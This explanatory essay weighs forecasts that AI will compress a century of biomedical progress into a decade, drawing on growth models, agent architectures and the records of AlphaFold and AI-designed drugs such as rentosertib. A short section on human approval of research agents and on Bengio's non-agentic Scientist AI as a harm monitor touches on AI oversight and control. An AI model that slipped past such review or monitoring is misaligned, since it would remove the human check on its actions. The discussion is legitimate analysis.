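Their calculation uses a standard equation from growth economics, in which the growth rate of technology equals

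α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster. The exponent −2.4 means ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Both values come from Bloom and his co-authors, whose paper on declining research productivity seemed to count against Amodei.

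In this equation the usual 4% annual growth in research effort produces technological growth of 1.25% a year. Making progress ten times faster takes two changes:

1. Research effort must jump 21.5-fold at the start, because 21.5^0.75 is 10.
2. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Over ten years that multiplies it by another 29.

Together these come to about 620. Effort can't jump 21.5-fold overnight, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate a path on which it doubles every year and ends up about 1,000 times higher. They multiply this by ten to allow for physical experiments and equipment, which brings the required increase to 10,000-fold.

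They compare this with the growth they expect in AI research effort over the same decade. In their conservative scenario, developers can't make training runs any larger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Better algorithms and more chips still raise AI effort fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. (They write ten billion at one point, but their table and the fivefold rate both give ten million.) In the aggressive scenario, AI effort grows about a hundred trillion-fold. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, would grow ten billion-fold in a decade if recent trends held. Computing power isn't the same as research, but this suggests that ten million-fold is not an extreme estimate.

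Even the conservative scenario therefore exceeds the requirement a thousandfold. If the equation is right, MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade could hold even if they greatly overestimated AI growth.

### Does this calculation apply to medicine?

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug trials can't easily go faster and that extra thinking becomes less useful if laboratories don't grow too. One of their replies is that progress depends on the average across all fields, so the slowest ones don't hold back the total. They say a century of development could happen in a decade even with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and other fields moved fast enough. That reply may defend their own forecast, but it doesn't support Amodei's, which is about biomedical progress specifically.

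*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how easily AI systems can check their ideas. In mathematics, a computer can verify a proof written in a language such as Lean. The paper suggests that AI could help with one part of checking medical ideas by matching patients to trials, which would save staff from reading through health records.

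Their other replies are more relevant to biology. With so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best experiments, reanalyze existing data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories and, later, robots to run them. All of this is plausible, but the tenfold allowance doesn't follow from any of it.

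In a footnote, they instead calculate total effort as thinking to the power 0.7 times physical inputs to the power 0.3, taking the 0.7 from labor's share of research spending. If physical inputs don't grow, a 1,000-fold increase in total effort requires about 19,000 times as much thinking. That is nearly twice what they allowed for, but still far less than ten million.

In another, more damaging footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if researchers run out of work they can do in parallel, so that progress increasingly depends on experiments they must do one after another. A ten million-fold increase in effort then makes technology grow only about 13 times faster, even if ideas don't get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, they admit, the case "no longer seems clear". Drug development looks more like this scenario than the one in their main text, because each phase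 waits for the one before.

They also accept that a fixed lag of a few years could delay the start of the accelerated decade, but say the lag wouldn't prevent it. Amodei can't make the same argument, because he counts from the arrival of powerful AI.

### The economists' weak links

Many growth economists think that abundant intelligence will speed up progress much less than this. A 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones makes an influential version of their argument, treating AI as the latest stage in the automation of tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarizes the argument as saying that bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, although growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

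Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, develop this into a model of "weak links", in which output depends on many essential tasks and can never exceed the output of the scarcest one. They ask how much total output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the amount of everything else stayed the same. For software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy, the gain would be about 2% or less. For cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy, it would be 18%. Their formula implies that output would rise only 3.6-fold if machines were infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks.

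Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. This is a useful warning about MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten million-fold growth, since it shows that a huge increase in one input may not increase output proportionally. The comparison is imperfect because powerful AI would choose hypotheses, which transistors never did.

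The economists' evidence also partly supports Amodei. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950. Automating new tasks removes weak links one at a time, and the same could happen in biology if robots took over laboratory work. The estimate is preliminary, and it relies on asking ChatGPT how much of each industry was automated in each period, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

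Critics object mainly to the speed of automation in these models. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper reaches 13%. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

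### Can thought replace experiments?

The two camps assume different values for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote formula assumes a value of one, so every tenfold increase in thinking multiplies total research effort by five, without limit, even if nobody runs more experiments. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3. At any value below one, more thinking alone can raise research effort only up to a ceiling.

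Their formula for the ceiling is (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where c is the automated tasks' share of costs and σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes 1/(1 − c), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. The table applies the formula to MacAskill and Moorhouse's split of 70% thinking and 30% physical inputs, a calculation neither pair made. It shows how far unlimited thinking could raise research effort if the physical inputs stayed fixed. A century of progress in a decade requires about a 1,000-fold increase in research effort.

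| Elasticity between thinking and physical inputs | Maximum increase in research effort |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times |
| 0.75 | 37 times |
| 0.9 | about 51,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

The maximum passes 1,000 at an elasticity of about 0.85. Below that, no amount of AI can reach 1,000 by itself, and increasing AI effort a hundred trillion-fold achieves little more than increasing it ten million-fold.

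Nobody has measured this elasticity for biomedical research. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 describes tasks across the whole economy, and MacAskill and Moorhouse take their 0.7 from spending data but assume the elasticity of one. Benjamin Jones, the other Jones of the 2019 paper, comes closest to the right question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, the effect of AI on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He calls the gains "marginal returns to intelligence" and proposes measuring them field by field, with cancer treatment as one example. These returns could easily be high for designing proteins and low for testing whether a drug prevents dementia.

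The elasticity matters less if the physical inputs grow too, because the ceiling rises in proportion to them. At an elasticity of 0.5, those inputs would have to grow about 300-fold in a decade to allow a 1,000-fold increase in research effort. Companies could perhaps build laboratory robots on that scale, but the number of patients available for trials can't grow 300-fold.

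## Do the forecasts depend on autonomous general agents?

The calculations so far treat AI as a quantity of thinking, without saying what kind of system does it. Some could come from a program that predicts protein shapes, and some from a million artificial scientists. Amodei has the scientists in mind. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including inventing new methods and designing experiments. It would run the experiments through laboratory robots or by giving people instructions, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students. Many biologists object that AI can analyze data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of the wrong kind of AI, which he calls the most common misconception about his view.

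His argument needs something like virtual biologists because he claims that a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery. A better analysis tool helps existing scientists but doesn't increase their number. Virtual biologists would add as many researchers as the available computers could run, and they could pursue many separate discoveries at once.

### The evidence comes from narrow tools

Amodei's best evidence is his proof of principle, AlphaFold, which by his own account is a narrow tool. That makes it a different kind of system from an autonomous general agent. In a footnote, he says AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, a related program that designs proteins to stick to a chosen target, are perhaps the most powerful existing example of AI transforming biology.

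AlphaFold shows that a computer can solve an important biological problem better than human experts could. But people chose the problem, decided what to do with the answers, and trained the system on protein structures that other scientists had spent decades measuring and depositing in a public archive. Transformer's *Why AI Won't Cure Cancer Anytime Soon* points out that there is no comparable "Cancer Data Bank", and that the molecular problems AI solves best are the furthest from disease.

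In another footnote, Amodei defines "intelligence" as a general ability to solve problems across diverse domains. AlphaFold has no such ability. Its success shows that a system without general intelligence can be extremely useful to biologists, but it can't show that the returns to intelligence, in his sense, are high.

The essay suggests that general AI would contribute partly by helping people build specialized tools. Footnote 14 lists six discoveries that AI might make possible, and the first is better tools like AlphaFold, which a general AI would help build. The other five are results, such as more selective gene editing and control over stem cells, and Amodei doesn't say what kind of AI would produce them. Human engineers can also build specialized tools, as they did with AlphaFold, so a general system would save time in building them but isn't strictly necessary.

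In his footnote 10, Amodei writes that AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine because experiments and other limits would still hold science back. Some commentators attribute a stronger claim to him. The journalist Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, writes that Amodei relies on recursive self-improvement, in which each model trains a better one until the result "solves everything".

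### Generality, autonomy and ability

Amodei's "powerful AI" combines three properties that don't have to come together: generality, autonomy, and ability above that of the best humans.

AlphaFold outperforms every human at predicting protein structures, but it is narrow and does nothing until someone gives it a sequence. Adam, a robot built by Ross King and his colleagues in Britain, was narrow but autonomous. In 2009 they reported that it had formed hypotheses about which yeast genes encode certain enzymes, then run the experiments to test them. A chatbot that can answer questions about any subject but can't act is general but not autonomous.

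The argument for a tenfold speedup depends more on some of the three properties than on others. Amodei writes that discovery would accelerate with "a lot more talented, creative researchers". Millions of systems as good as a strong human scientist might meet that condition, even if none was smarter than a Nobel laureate. Generality matters more, because he expects many of the discoveries to come from connecting things that biologists already know.

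He is less consistent about autonomy. His definition of powerful AI compares the system to a smart employee, who works toward goals set by a boss. But he compares the virtual biologist to a principal investigator, the scientist who runs a laboratory and usually decides what it will study. A system could do an employee's work very well without being allowed to run the laboratory.

Some retellings leave autonomy out. IBTimes UK describes his vision as AI that generates hypotheses, designs experiments, analyzes results and recommends what to investigate next. A system limited to giving advice could do all four.

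### Four ways to organize the research

These properties can be combined in many ways. Four arrangements cover most of what people propose for biology.

| Arrangement | What people still do | What it could supply to Amodei's argument | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialized tools run by scientists | Choose problems, run experiments, interpret results | New ways to measure, predict and design | Each tool solves only the problem its makers chose |
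| A general model that only advises | Make every decision and carry it out | Connections between fields; better choice of experiments | The number of projects that people can run |
| An agent that runs tools with human approval | Set goals, approve steps, do much of the bench work | Much of a researcher's work, on several projects at once | The time and understanding of the people who approve |
| An autonomous research organization | Work that robots can't do; supervision from outside | The extra talent and parallel projects, as Amodei describes them | Experiments, money and equipment |

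At Insitro, a drug company that the computer scientist Daphne Koller founded in 2018, scientists use specialized machine-learning tools to find drug targets in human genetic data. According to Observer's *Daphne Koller on Why Insitro Skipped Biotech's Shortcut* (2026), Bristol Myers Squibb has chosen three of Insitro's targets for the nerve disease ALS. Insitro's lead candidate, for a liver disease, had been tested only in animals by July 2026, eight years after the company began. One company can't show how fast the method could be, but Koller doubts that more computing would eliminate the wait, telling Observer, "You cannot make a cell grow faster by throwing more GPUs at it."

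A general model that only advises could have told Zhang about CRISPR years before he heard of it, but it would not have given his laboratory more people to test versions of Cas9. People would still do the work, so such a model would make each scientist more productive without creating the large new population of researchers that Amodei wants.

An agent working under human approval comes closer. The number of reviewers needed depends on how often the agents ask for approval. If a million agents each asked for one decision a day, and a scientist could review 50 requests a day, the agents would need 20,000 reviewers, a large but imaginable workforce. If each agent asked 100 times a day, they would need two million.

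The slowdown also depends on the task. If a scientist takes a day to approve an experiment in which cells grow for two weeks, the cycle lasts 15 days instead of 14. If the next step is a ten-minute calculation, a day's wait makes it take 145 times as long. A laboratory would therefore lose little time if it let agents calculate freely and required approval only before each experiment. But the reviewers must understand what they approve, and people who check the plans of a system smarter than any of them may end up approving nearly everything.

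An autonomous research organization would remove that check and the wait it causes. It would decide what to study, divide the work among thousands of agents, order materials and direct the human staff. This arrangement is the closest match to a "country of geniuses", and the only one that supplies both extra talent and parallel work without depending on people's attention. But Amodei's last premise is that medicine mostly follows once the discoveries exist, and no arrangement ensures that. Drugs designed by such an organization would still have to go through trials in patients.

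### Why general agents might be necessary

The best argument for general AI is that many of Amodei's examples required someone to combine distant fields. Neuroscientists developed optogenetics, for instance, by borrowing light-sensitive proteins that biologists had found in green algae. A program trained only to predict protein structures could not have proposed this, because it has no information about what neuroscientists need. Specialized tools also learn from the data that existing methods produce, so they are poorly suited to inventing new ones. This is a strong argument against relying on specialized tools alone, but a weaker one for autonomy, because a general model could suggest the idea and people could test it.

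Autonomy matters most after an idea has been suggested, because new methods usually fail at first and their inventors have to try many variations. An agent that can write software, run it, read the error and try again may get through hundreds of attempts overnight. This would help most with computational work, which includes building specialized tools. If agents could build a tool like AlphaFold in a month, researchers could have one for many problems that no team of engineers now has time to tackle, though each tool would still need suitable data.

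In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, responded to company leaders, including Amodei, who expect AI's benefits to come largely through research. They examined the tasks in research jobs, including those of medical scientists, and concluded that abstract reasoning is enough for only some of these tasks. Others require operating software over long projects, coordinating with colleagues or handling equipment. They argued that an AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs in the economy.

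If they are right, a system that is good only at science can't automate biology. But their argument is about replacing researchers completely. A tool that does one task well, such as a sequencing machine, can speed up a laboratory without doing the rest of the work. Their argument also creates a difficulty for Amodei, because the powerful AI he describes has no body. By their standard, it couldn't fully automate research until someone supplied robots or enough people to do the physical work.

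### Javorsky's case for the tools we have

Emilia Javorsky makes the most detailed argument against relying on more general AI. She is a physician who directs a program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Her *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) argues that a lack of intelligence isn't the main thing holding back new treatments. She writes that AI does best where it has complete rules or plentiful data, and that cancer offers neither. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) summarizes her as arguing that AI can't analyze patient data that nobody collected, and that a treatment is flawed if it may bankrupt the people who need it.

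She thinks existing AI is useful when experts apply it to well-defined problems. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she gives three examples: programs that read mammograms, programs that predict whether a new compound will be toxic, and programs that help surgeons see whether they have removed all of a tumor. In each case researchers had a large collection of examples with known answers. The benefits to patients are harder to establish. Demsas cites a 12% reduction in cancers that appear between screenings in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, but the difference could be due to chance.

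Javorsky supports her claim about intelligence with weak statistics. She writes that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, yet cures didn't keep pace. The 73-day figure is a forecast that Peter Densen, a medical educator, made in 2011. Doubling that fast would mean a 32-fold increase every year, far more than the growth in medical publications. Having more papers also isn't the same as being better able to understand them.

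She also says that American drug approvals and cancer deaths have stayed largely flat. But the FDA approved about 46 new drugs a year from 2015 to 2024, roughly twice as many as in the 2000s, and the cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, according to the American Cancer Society. Much of that fall came from people giving up smoking, which fits her broader view that medicine isn't short of cleverness. Survival has also barely improved for some cancers. Her father died of esophageal cancer, whose five-year survival rate was 20% when he was diagnosed and 21.9% fourteen years later.

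Her point about laboratories is stronger. She told the interviewer that there are already more scientists than the available benches, equipment and research money can support. If so, virtual scientists would face the same shortages. Amodei could reply that exceptional scientists are still scarce and would design cheaper and more informative experiments. Nobody has shown how much more an exceptional scientist can learn from the same number of benches.

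Javorsky's plan, *The Roadmap Forward*, begins with support for specialized AI in nine areas, including drug discovery, genetics and the design of clinical trials. It then calls for more spending on promising parts of cancer medicine, such as screening, shared patient data and trials that test several drugs at once. Finally, it lists ten obstacles that would limit AI of any kind:

- Four concern data. Researchers lack a detailed picture of healthy biology, reliable surrogate endpoints, laboratory models that predict human results, and records of failed experiments.
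- Three concern money. Companies can earn more from long-term treatment than from cures, some useful drugs will never be profitable, and funders prefer safe research to unconventional ideas.
- Three concern institutions. Regulators approve drugs for the average patient, faster approval can endanger people, and AI may strengthen bad incentives that already exist.

*The Roadmap Forward* calls surrogate endpoints the most valuable technical problem in medicine. If doctors could tell early that a treatment was working, trials that take a decade might take a few years. Confirming that an early sign predicts the outcome would still take at least one full course of the disease.

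Amodei's supporters can answer that he already accepts most of this. His essay lists slow experiments, missing data, biological complexity and human rules as limits on what intelligence can achieve. He expects AI to get around them gradually by inventing better measurements, replacing some animal experiments and improving the trial system. The disagreement is therefore about whether a virtual biologist could produce the missing data and better models faster than people can. Javorsky's examples of past failures don't settle this, because no AI has yet been able to run the whole research process.

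Many of the obstacles Javorsky describes also hold back specialized tools. She notes that researchers used AI to discover halicin, an antibiotic, by 2020, but patients still can't get it, which she blames on the poor profits from antibiotics. The AI was a specialized tool, and finding the molecule didn't make antibiotics more profitable. Her case is a convincing reason not to neglect these problems while waiting for superintelligence, but it is less helpful for judging whether general or specialized systems would do more once the problems were solved.

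Her roadmap even relies on a general model in one place. It proposes AI that searches the literature for neglected hypotheses and for findings that contradict the dominant view. This requires a model that can read and reason about all of biology, acting as an adviser. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with her that technology alone won't solve the problem, but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms.

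Demsas reports a separate doubt from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who says that language models do well on tasks where someone can check the answer, but that curing cancer involves many tasks where nobody can. This is a particular problem for autonomous agents, which may take many steps before a result shows that an early one was wrong. Supervision doesn't fully solve it, since human reviewers often can't check the answer either.

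### Can people have the benefits without the agents?

Two other proposals are mainly about safety. Karl von Wendt, a German novelist, argued in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023) that narrow AI could deliver nearly everything people hope to get from general AI, including longer lives and new treatments. If so, building general AI would add little benefit despite its large risk.

Testing this claim tends to favor narrow tools, because people will list benefits they can already name, and naming a problem goes partway toward defining a task for a narrow tool. In 1995, no list of desirable inventions would have included a gene editor made from a bacterial immune system. A general system may be most valuable for discoveries that nobody would have thought to ask for, and Amodei's argument depends on there being hundreds of them.

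Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants AI that is general but not autonomous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first would propose theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each is to be true. The second would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and couldn't act in the world.

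A cancer researcher could ask the system how likely a drug is to shrink a certain tumor, or which experiment would best distinguish two theories of why the tumor resists treatment. People would run the experiment and give the result to the system, which would revise its probabilities. This is a general model that only advises, possibly with far more than human ability. It could supply most of the ingenuity that Amodei's argument relies on while leaving people in charge of every action.

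Bengio and his colleagues recognize that someone could turn such a system back into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then doing what it recommends. Competition would encourage this, for example at a drug company whose rival runs agents overnight. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems able to choose their own actions and data will learn more efficiently than systems that wait for questions, and that users will prefer them because they save time.

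Bengio and his colleagues also propose a partial answer, in which a Scientist AI could estimate the probability that each action of a separate agent would cause harm, and block those above a limit. That would ease the load on human reviewers in a supervised laboratory, and it might catch dangers they would miss. But it works only if the estimates are reliable, and no large-scale system existed to test it on when the idea was published.

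### Does delaying general AI cost lives?

People who want to move fast use the forecasts to make a moral argument that if general AI will cure cancer, people whom a cure would have saved will die in every year of delay. Tristan Harris, the host of the Center for Humane Technology interview, says supporters of this argument speak of an "invisible graveyard". He puts cancer deaths at almost 10 million a year. The 95% cut that Amodei forecasts would prevent about 9.5 million of them, so on the simplest calculation a one-year delay would lead to that many deaths.

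The calculation assumes that general AI would deliver the cure and that a year's delay in AI would postpone the cure by a full year, but either assumption could be wrong. If specialized tools could bring half of the benefit on the same schedule, the harm from delay would fall by half. If researchers need several years to collect patient data or validate a surrogate endpoint, they can do that while AI developers wait, and a later AI would start with better information. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors have also called Amodei's timeline impossible, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026).

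The calculation also leaves out the risk of moving fast. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.12 percentage points would save about 9.5 million lives on average. If general AI could prevent every death, about 60 million a year, the reduction needed to offset a year's delay would be about 0.7 points. These sums count only people alive now and treat all deaths alike. They also don't show whether a delay would reduce the risk, and it might not if less careful developers caught up. But the number of cancer deaths can't settle the argument by itself.

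Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that Amodei described his hopes for medicine but warned of misuse, economic disruption and loss of human control. According to the article, he also said Anthropic wouldn't let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development.

Javorsky uses the harm of delay as an argument against pursuing superintelligence. People with cancer can't wait for a future system, she says, and money spent on superintelligence isn't available for research that could help them sooner. She compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with a projected $540 billion of private spending on AI in 2026. The comparison doesn't show that investors in data centers would otherwise have paid for cancer research. Most of them expect to profit from selling AI to businesses of every kind.

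Emma Pierson, a professor of AI, has a more personal stake in the answer. At 20 she learned she carried a mutation that put her at very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Around that time she met Amodei, who then worked at a lab developing early cancer tests. He became her mentor, helped her prepare for the scholarship that paid for her doctorate, and warned her away from screening companies that exaggerated what they could do.

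Pierson gave her answer in the title of a June 2026 essay for The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. Her choice doesn't refute the claim that delay leads to deaths, and other patients may reasonably choose differently, especially those who are already ill. But others make that claim on behalf of people like her, and she would accept the added risk. How much slower AI development would increase her risk depends on whether the screening and drugs she may need require general agents or could come from specialized tools.

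## What have specialized biology models achieved, and where do they stop?

AlphaFold has the best-documented record of any specialized tool in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do in the body and which drugs can stick to it. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for more than 50 years. By 2021 scientists had measured the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins but knew the sequences of billions.

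### How AlphaFold gets from a sequence to a shape

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the second and best-known version of the system. In outline, it works like this:

1. AlphaFold searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, because a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. The sequences therefore contain clues about which parts of the chain sit side by side.
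2. A neural network keeps two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of amino acids in the protein, and passes information between them through 48 layers. Geometry helps to rule out mistakes. If A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.
3. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them until they form a structure. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.
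4. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable its prediction is for each amino acid, so a biologist knows which parts to trust.

DeepMind trained the network on protein structures released by April 2018. It then used the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins, kept the predictions that looked most reliable, and trained a new network on those and the original structures. For a protein of 384 amino acids, the finished network takes about a minute on one graphics chip, plus the time to search the databases.

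Since 1994, researchers have tested such programs in a regular contest called CASP. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, contestants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes other groups are still measuring, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). That is less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The next best entry had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

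That contest covered only 87 pieces of protein. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 newer structures with no close match in the training data, and the typical error was 1.46 ångströms. Accuracy fell substantially when the databases held fewer than about 30 related sequences, and the model was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins. It also normally predicts one shape for each protein, although many proteins move between several.

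### Why this problem suited AI

Transformer attributes AlphaFold's success to three features of the problem: a huge, clean database to learn from, a single well-defined output (a three-dimensional shape), and existing ways to check the answers.

The database, the Protein Data Bank, was the expensive part. It opened in 1971 and stores measured structures in a standard format. The American organization that helps run it estimates that measuring a typical structure again would cost about $100,000. At that price, measuring the 100,000 different proteins whose structures were known in 2021 would cost about $10 billion.

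The independent check also let DeepMind test each change to the network quickly. Measuring a protein is slow, so DeepMind could not have waited for a new experiment each time. The archive already held protein measurements, so DeepMind could withhold some, have the network predict them and score the results immediately.

### What changed in biology

AlphaFold quickly expanded the number of proteins whose shapes biologists could look up. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold gave predictions it rated as reliable for 58%. Much of the rest is in stretches of protein with no fixed shape, so a better program might not help.

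Laboratories use these predictions to decide which experiments to run. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna used AlphaFold to look for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. The search identified Tmem81, a protein whose role in fertilization was unknown, and experiments in zebrafish and mice showed that males need it to be fertile. AlphaFold also helps scientists interpret blurry images from electron microscopes.

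The overall effect on research is harder to measure. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies how to make science more productive, found that structural biologists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel protein structures. More ambitious laboratories may have adopted it sooner, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole difference. Even if it did, a 40% gain among scientists who work directly on protein structure is far below the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

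### From shapes to drugs and DNA

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit with other molecules, including drugs and DNA. In a test on 428 measured pairs of a protein and a small molecule, it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of the right position about 76% of the time. Vina, a standard program for this task, did so 52% of the time, even though it was given the protein's measured shape.

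AlphaFold 3 predicts where a molecule sits on a protein, but not how tightly it binds. Its predictions may also depend partly on similar examples in its training data. Researchers at the University of Basel changed the amino acids in a protein's binding pocket so that a molecule should no longer fit, and AlphaFold 3 often still placed the molecule there. Chemists therefore have less reason to trust it on unfamiliar proteins, where a prediction would be most useful.

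In September 2024, DeepMind reported laboratory tests of AlphaProteo, its program for designing proteins. The program produced proteins that bound seven of the eight targets tested, with between 9% and 88% of the designs binding, depending on the target. It failed on the eighth, TNF-alpha, a protein involved in rheumatoid arthritis. Scientists at the Francis Crick Institute found that some of the designs stopped the COVID virus from infecting cells. A protein that binds its target in a dish may still be useless as a medicine, for example because the body destroys it or the immune system attacks it.

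AlphaGenome, from 2025, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing that DNA would affect nearby genes, for example by making one more active. It beat the best earlier programs in 22 of 24 comparisons with existing laboratory data. It is less reliable when the DNA that controls a gene is more than 100,000 letters away from it, and DeepMind didn't design it to predict a person's risk of disease.

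Researchers have also used models to write new DNA. In 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo, a model trained on the DNA of many organisms, to design whole genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They built and tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses. A success rate of about 5% would be far too low for a clinical trial, but it was good enough here because each test was quick and cheap.

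Isomorphic Labs announced a drug design system in February 2026. The company says the system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of unfamiliar proteins and drug molecules, and that it predicts binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based methods. The company made these comparisons itself and published no laboratory results for new drugs alongside them. Hassabis said in January 2025 that the company would have drugs in human trials by the end of that year, and a year later he gave the date as the end of 2026.

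### Rentosertib: the furthest test of AI from start to finish

Rentosertib, a pill from Insilico Medicine, has gone further in human trials than any other drug for which AI chose the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients live three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the trial.

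Insilico used one AI system to search for a protein that drives the scarring. It picked TNIK, an enzyme that cancer researchers had already studied. Another system then generated molecules to fit a known part of the enzyme. Insilico's paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that getting from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, gives three to five years as the industry's usual time.

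The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, doctors randomly assigned the patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and they could keep taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested whether the drug was safe.

The result that made headlines was a change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters among patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 among those on placebo. TechBio 3.0 gives about 80 milliliters as the smallest change that matters to patients, so the average gain, if real, was large enough to be useful.

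But each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC gives 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of average changes compatible with the data. The range was a gain of 11 to 186 milliliters for the highest dose, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 milliliters, with a range from slightly below zero to about 245. So chance could still explain the difference, although a real benefit is more likely than not.

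Safety is also a concern, because seven patients stopped treatment after liver injury or poor liver function. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease that can harm the liver. Twelve of the 18 patients on the highest dose (67%) completed treatment, compared with 88% of those on placebo. Quality-of-life results were mostly inconclusive. Forced vital capacity is a surrogate endpoint, and a 12-week trial can't show whether patients live longer.

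Another AI company's experience shows why longer trials matter. Recursion tested a drug called REC-994 in 62 patients with a disease of the brain's blood vessels. After a year, scans suggested that the higher dose was shrinking the damaged areas. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

The first patient in rentosertib's larger Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The trial will compare a year of treatment with placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers, and its main results are due in October 2029. One of the lead investigators expects approval, if all goes well, three to four years after Phase 3 began, which would be late 2029 or 2030.

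Insilico named the candidate in early 2021, so the project began around 2019 and would take 10 or 11 years. AI may have saved 1.5 to 3.5 years. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a single drug, in which a tenfold improvement in discovery made the whole process less than 1.5 times faster.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

AI might help more by producing drugs that fail less often. In the best-known count, from 2024, Madura Jayatunga of Boston Consulting Group and colleagues looked at drugs from companies that specialize in AI. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs (88%) had succeeded, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase 2. With so few drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

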